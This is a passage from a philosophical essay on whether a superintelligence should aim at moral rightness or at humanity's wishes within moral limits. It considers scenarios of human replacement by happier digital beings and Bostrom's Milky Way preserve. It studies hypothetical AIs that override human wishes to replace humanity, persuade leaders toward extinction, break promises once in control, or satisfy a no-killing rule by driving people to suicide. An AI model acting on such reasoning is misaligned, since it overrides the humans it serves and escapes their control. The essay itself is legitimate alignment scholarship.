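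This principle protects humanity in a way that narrow views don't. Creating the first super-beneficiaries adds a group, so it doesn't make the world better, and we have no reason to do it. If they come into existence anyway, both groups belong to the world's history whatever happens next. A future in which humans die out is then comparable to one they share with super-beneficiaries, and Hong can say that extinction is worse.

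The drawback is that Group Prioritarianism cannot rank KEEP above PHASE OUT, since only PHASE OUT contains super-beneficiaries. Under the principle, PHASE OUT is worse only than a shared future. Hong admits another drawback, that forming a new group through oppression no longer makes the world better but doesn't make it worse either. A weaker principle could treat effects on groups as one consideration among several, but then the enormous gain in total well-being might justify replacing humanity.

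Hong also raises a worry about two groups, The Few and The Masses. The Few are a handful of extremely happy royals, while The Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The Masses have more well-being in total, so if the curve is flat enough at high totals, it is better to create one more royal with a mediocre life than to double the well-being of everyone in The Masses. Neither the square root nor the logarithm has this result, so the objection applies only to curves that flatten out faster. On a logarithm, doubling a group's total always adds about 0.69, and one mediocre life adds less than that to a group that already has far more well-being than the newcomer.

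Hong considers accepting the result where it does arise. Humans are The Few compared with insects and The Masses compared with super-beneficiaries. A theory that always favored the happiest group would give everything to the super-beneficiaries, and one that always favored the least happy might give everything to insects. He is looking for a theory between these two.

The view also makes present claims depend on ancient history. If the ancient Egyptians had a golden age, Hong's theory might tell us to give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian instead of an equally well-off Egyptian. He welcomes this because it can explain why we owe reparations to groups that were once oppressed. But it could also count against humans when the first super-beneficiaries appear, because their group would have almost no past well-being, while humanity would have thousands of years of it. Under the square root,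 the super-beneficiaries would have priority until their group had enjoyed a million times as much well-being as ours.

The result also depends on which groups count. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and the total view if everyone belongs to one group, and both views favor replacement. Hong suggests grouping individuals by features that explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But super-beneficiaries might not be a single group. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If there were 99 equally efficient kinds of super-beneficiary and each counted separately, humanity's share under the logarithm would fall from 50% to 1%.

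In a more extreme version, every super-beneficiary is its own group. Hong replies that we could not bring this about without treating each of them completely differently. That seems right for a human society, but a superintelligence could probably manage 99 kinds. He also argues that we have to consult our judgments about who should get what to identify the relevant groups. For example, people with exactly as much well-being as Bob don't count as a relevant group, because it would be absurd to give them priority. This is a sensible way for humans to develop a theory when they already believe that humanity should survive, but an AI that didn't share that belief could use the same method and draw the groups differently.

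## Do these reasons justify making permissibility the AI's target?

Someone who fears that humans will be replaced might want to give a superintelligence the target MP (follow humanity's extrapolated wishes within moral limits) instead of MR (do whatever is right). Choosing MP for this reason is a permissibility hedge. How much it protects humans depends on which morality is true, because an AI with either target has to work that out before it acts.

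### The two targets under four moralities

Suppose the AI identifies the true morality, humanity's extrapolated wishes favor KEEP, and MR means doing the best of the permissible acts. The table shows what the AI would do if its only options were KEEP and KILL, or KEEP and PHASE OUT.

| True morality | KEEP or KILL? | KEEP or PHASE OUT? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We must always maximize total value | KILL under both targets | PHASE OUT under both targets |
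| More value is better, but we may decline great sacrifices | MR: KILL. MP: KEEP | MR: PHASE OUT. MP: KEEP |
| Rights forbid killing, and more value is otherwise better but optional | KEEP under both targets | MR: PHASE OUT. MP: KEEP |
| Only harm to existing people counts | KEEP under both targets | MR: either. MP: KEEP |

If we must always maximize total value, only one act is permissible, so the two targets are the same. The hedge therefore fails in the hedonium scenario, which is the reason people want a hedge.

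If rights forbid killing, an AI with the target MR already refuses to kill anyone, so MP gives no extra protection against KILL. MP can still help against PHASE OUT, which need not violate anyone's rights. D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who finds no obvious contractualist objection to voluntary extinction. He adds that an AI might only have to persuade a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else. He thinks the result could still be a tragedy, as many suicides under social pressure are. An AI with the target MR would have a reason to start such a campaign if PHASE OUT were the best permissible outcome. MP removes that reason, unless morality requires the best outcome whenever achieving it violates no one's rights. PHASE OUT would then be compulsory under both targets.

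If only harm to existing people counts, KILL is wrong and MP is again unnecessary. If the living person doesn't mind being in the last generation, KEEP and PHASE OUT tie. MP would break the tie in humanity's favor, but so would a version of MR that used people's wishes to break ties. If she does mind, PHASE OUT harms her, so the AI chooses KEEP under both targets.

MP makes the most difference when replacement is best but optional. This is the only row in which MP prevents KILL, because a morality of this kind has no special rule against killing, only an exemption for people who would have to give up too much. A person may refuse to die so that five strangers can live, but a bystander who can save either her or the five would give up nothing, and many people think the bystander should save the five. The AI looks more like the bystander. If it acts on its own account, it might not be permitted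 to choose KEEP, and the second row of the table would become the same as the first.

A defender of the hedge can reply that the AI acts for humanity, as a lawyer acts for a client. A lawyer may turn down a settlement that the client has no duty to accept, even though the lawyer wouldn't lose anything by accepting it. This seems a natural way to understand an AI instructed to carry out people's wishes. PHASE OUT raises a further difficulty because the living person keeps her 100 units. The exemption covers PHASE OUT only if the end of humanity is itself a great sacrifice for people who care about what comes after them.

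The hedge also depends on what people would want after extrapolation. Shiller thinks engineering our own replacement would be the decent thing to do. If people agreed with him once they had matured into who they would like to be, an AI with the target MP would carry out PHASE OUT too.

### A dilemma for the hedge

The person-affecting view that the claims of existing people outweigh the happiness of possible beings does little to justify choosing MP. If the view is true, a competent AI with the target MR would find that out and spare the humans without any hedge. If it is false, it seems a poor moral reason for restricting what the AI may do.

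This is like a taxpayer who hires an excellent accountant and believes she can deduct the cost of her horse. The accountant will make the deduction without prompting if the law allows it, and if it doesn't, the taxpayer's belief gives her no legal reason to insist. Appealing to a right not to be killed to defend the hedge raises the same problem.

One could try to avoid this problem by giving the AI a theory of value that favors humans, whether or not the theory is true. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, explains why this could go wrong. In his example, the resources that keep 100 humans happy could make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier. The AI's makers train it to act as though some collection of humans were more valuable than any collection of super-beneficiaries. If this is false, the AI may find strong evidence against it and change its mind. The makers could instill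 the belief too firmly for the AI to give up, but it would then distort the AI's other beliefs. The AI might conclude that humans are valuable because of their DNA, and replace us with many creatures that have human DNA and feel nothing.

The dilemma assumes that the AI is good at ethics and that its makers gave it the target they intended. Without those assumptions, moral uncertainty provides a separate case for the hedge. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that the case for objective moral truth isn't nearly decisive enough to stake humanity's future on. People can accept this whatever they think of person-affecting views, which matter to the argument only because they might be true.

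### What if people are free to refuse?

Person-affecting reasons might make it permissible to favor existing people without making it wrong to do otherwise. Suppose that KILL is the best outcome but that those who would die for it are morally free to refuse. A competent AI with the target MR would discover this freedom but still bring about KILL, because its instructions are to do what is best. Similarly, someone who always did what was morally best would give a kidney to a stranger even though she knew she was free to keep it. MP lets people use their freedom. In this case the person-affecting claim is true and the hedge still makes a difference, which is a good answer to the dilemma.

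The answer is incomplete because it doesn't explain why the decision belongs to existing humans. The artificial beings would gain far more than humans would lose, and if the AI created them, the choice would have affected them too. A defender has to claim that only those who exist whatever the AI chooses get a say, and that claim needs its own argument. Another problem is that MP goes by what humanity as a whole would want. If nobody had a right not to be killed, the majority could sacrifice someone who wanted to live.

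Barrington makes a related point about authority. He says that a small number of engineers have no right to create technology directed at destroying people's lives and communities around the world, and that we don't let elected officials maximize expected value without constraints. A health minister who correctly calculated that closing every rural hospital would save lives overall would still need the authority to close them.

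This is an objection to what the engineers do, whereas the dilemma is about what the AI would discover. Building an AI with the target MR could be wrong even if everything the AI did afterwards was right, and in that case the AI would be too late to prevent the wrong, however competent it was. MP requires the AI to shut down if its makers acted wrongly in building it, so it at least addresses the problem. But if maximizing total value is a duty, engineers whose AI brings about the best outcome have presumably acted rightly, and the shutdown clause doesn't apply.

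### Reasons that are not moral

People can also want to survive without claiming that their survival is morally justified. D'Alessandro borrows an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Andrea can move far away to attend a private college, which is important to her long-held plans, or stay at home and attend the local university so that she can support her struggling family. She is morally required to stay, yet Dorsey thinks it would be appropriate, all things considered, for her to go. D'Alessandro suggests that we might similarly have compelling reasons to prevent extinction even if bringing it about would be morally right, for example because extinction would ruin our long-term plans and because humanity's perseverance makes an incomparably great story.

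The dilemma doesn't undermine such reasons, because they don't depend on any moral theory being true. When KEEP is permissible, they are enough to justify the hedge. Just as nobody has to give a moral reason for keeping both kidneys, people who are permitted to go on living don't have to give one for wanting an AI that lets them.

When KEEP is impermissible, such reasons may justify resisting replacement, but they don't justify choosing MP, since an AI with that target would replace everyone. They may not be strong enough to justify resistance either. Andrea's family loses some emotional support if she leaves. If a million people would die because she left, few people would say that her plans took priority, and on the total view far more than a million lives are at stake in replacement. But Andrea would give up only a place at college by staying, whereas an existing person would lose their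 life under KILL.

KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked whether an objective morality would be relevant at all if we didn't care about it. Most people care about both morality and staying alive, so they may want an AI that mostly does what is right but leaves room for humans even when doing so is morally wrong.

### The Milky Way preserve

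Bostrom proposes something like this in *Superintelligence*. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The AI could convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, for us. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. In the remaining galaxy, humans and other animals could build civilizations that lasted billions of years, and perhaps develop into something better than human.

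Bostrom is inclined to prefer this to an all-hedonium universe. He says that anyone who prefers it lacks "an unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly", meaning that she doesn't give permissibility absolute priority over everything else she wants. He thinks she can still place great weight on morality.

If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, MP rules out the preserve, because the only permissible act is to convert everything and keeping even one galaxy for ourselves is wrong. An AI with MP as its target would refuse to set the galaxy aside, even if every human wanted it to. To get the preserve, the AI's makers would have to write an instruction that lets it act impermissibly when the moral loss is a small enough part of the whole. The loss here is about one part in a hundred billion. Shulman and Bostrom consider leaving 0.01% of resources to humans, a share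 ten million times as large.

An absolute duty not to kill, which Barrington favors, would also go beyond MP. An AI with this duty could believe that the super-beneficiaries would be more valuable and still refuse to kill anyone to make room for them, even if maximizing were morally required. Barrington has the AI round the expected seriousness of its violations so that the duty doesn't forbid every act that carries a tiny risk. Suppose the AI rounds the expected number of killings to the nearest hundredth. If a drive has a one in a million chance of killing somebody, the expected number rounds to zero, so the AI may take the drive if the benefits are worth the risk. A plan with a one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people has an expected 0.008 killings, which rounds up to 0.01, so the AI rejects it if some alternative rounds to zero.

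A duty like this protects people only against what its wording covers. Barrington mentions that an AI forbidden to kill could instead make people so miserable that they kill themselves. PHASE OUT would also satisfy the duty. The preserve offers more protection, because it gives humanity a place to continue.

These proposals all assume that the makers can choose the AI's target. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers the possibility that they can't. That possibility rests on three conditions: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. If these hold and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a superintelligence built for any purpose would eventually replace us, and the only protection would be not to build one. Haggstrom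 is skeptical that all three conditions hold. If they don't, the makers may have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe, and he calls the preserve "an astonishing compromise" between the two.

### Do the other galaxies matter?

In his earlier post on the preserve, Haggstrom denies that someone who chooses it can be placing great weight on morality. The choice affects only the Milky Way, since every other galaxy becomes hedonium either way, so he thinks we should judge it by what happens there. Perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive in the preserve, whereas the same galaxy could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier ones for a comparable time. For every being in the preserve, 10²¹ others would never exist. On the morality that Bostrom assumes to be true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than all other immoral acts in Earth's history combined.

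Bostrom defends the preserve by saying that it sacrifices very little "in fractional terms". Haggstrom answers that a murderer could equally point out that more than seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom is right on the total view, because value adds up, so losing 10⁴⁵ happy beings is equally bad whether there are a hundred billion other galaxies or none.

The fraction does reflect something about the person who chooses, since someone who cared nothing for morality would keep every galaxy, while Bostrom would give up all but one. But this may be less generous than it sounds. Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that human values seem easy to satisfy with limited resources. We would much rather be certain of having one galaxy than take a 1% chance of having a hundred. If so, humans would hardly miss the other galaxies, and giving them up is weak evidence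 of a great concern for morality.

A more promising reply is that murder has a victim, while beings who never exist lose nothing. This person-affecting reply isn't available in Bostrom's scenario, where hedonistic utilitarianism is true by assumption and rules out the distinction. If a person-affecting view is true instead, keeping the Milky Way wrongs nobody. Then the preserve is permissible, an AI with the target MP can provide it, and nobody needs to justify giving morality less than absolute priority.

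In the discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, the commenter diegocaleiro was "mildly shocked" by Haggstrom's objection. One of diegocaleiro's several replies was that humans would by then have devoted over 99.9% of the universe to good purposes, and that it would be profoundly uncaring to refuse them a galaxy to celebrate in. Many people will sympathize, but past good deeds don't usually justify exemptions of this kind. For example, a doctor who has saved a thousand patients may not neglect the next one.

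He also suggests that the universe may be infinite, in which case adding or removing a finite amount of good might make no moral difference. Another commenter, LawrenceC, asked whether any finite action would then matter, and diegocaleiro accepted that none would if moral value is a sum. This argument proves too much, because it would excuse KILL as well as the preserve and leave no reason to make hedonium anywhere.

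His best point is about bargaining. People may be more likely to build a well-behaved superintelligence if they expect to get something out of it. Suppose the chance that they succeed is 50% without a promise of the Milky Way. With a hundred billion other galaxies at stake, the promise increases the expected amount of hedonium if it raises that chance by more than five parts in a trillion, so even a strict utilitarian should be glad to make it. But once the AI is in control, it would produce more value by breaking the promise, so people would need some way to make sure that it kept its word. The bargain also doesn't depend on what existing people are owed, because it would work equally well whatever the builders wanted the galaxy for.

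Haggstrom admits that he shares the intuitive preference for the preserve, and that he might be tempted by the argument from fractions if the decision were his. He objects only to the claim that such a choice gives morality great weight. His objection seems to succeed on the total view, but it doesn't settle whether choosing the preserve would be unreasonable.

The claims of existing people could not justify reserving the Milky Way for humanity, because existing people could have excellent lives with much less. Most of the humans who would live there over billions of years are possible beings, just as the artificial minds are. So someone who wants the Milky Way for humanity has to appeal to the value of future human lives or to existing people's hopes for their descendants.

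KatjaGrace asked whether dividing space between morality and selfishness would be very good by our own values. It could be, if what people want for themselves fits inside one galaxy. But the division won't satisfy anyone whose values apply everywhere. A commenter gave the example of a society that prizes noble struggle and creates more suffering than happiness. People who care above all about preventing suffering would object to it no matter how far away it was, just as a total utilitarian objects to the preserve.

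### Concern for humans alone

Bostrom's 2024 paper also casts doubt on the motive behind the hedge. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilizations that span galaxies, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Such beings may have norms, much as countries and clubs do, and we may have moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms.

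He writes that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other beings on Earth "may be objectionable and unwise". He compares it to the selfishness of a person who pursues only her own interests, and suggests that it might be worse because we would be so junior. If several people sharing a sleeping compartment with her have all asked to keep the window open, a person may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if she is strong enough to close it against their wishes.

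A preserve could still be permissible. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might let newcomers use some of the resources they control for their own purposes, but the newcomers couldn't decide alone how much. He lists several ways to divide influence, such as one vote for each person, each civilization or each joule of free energy, and says we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us. The argument raises an equal problem for the hedonium AI. Bostrom warns that a hard maximizing mindset might itself be wrong, and an AI that converted a hundred billion galaxies without consulting anyone would show little regard for others in the cosmos.

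All this is speculative, since nobody knows whether there is a host or what its norms would be, and Bostrom mostly writes about what may be so. More simply, person-affecting views can't support concern for humans alone because the priority they give to existing beings isn't limited to humans. If there are already aliens or digital minds with their own interests, a person-affecting argument for letting existing people decide is also an argument for letting those beings decide too. MP would protect them from impermissible treatment, but the AI would follow only humanity's wishes.
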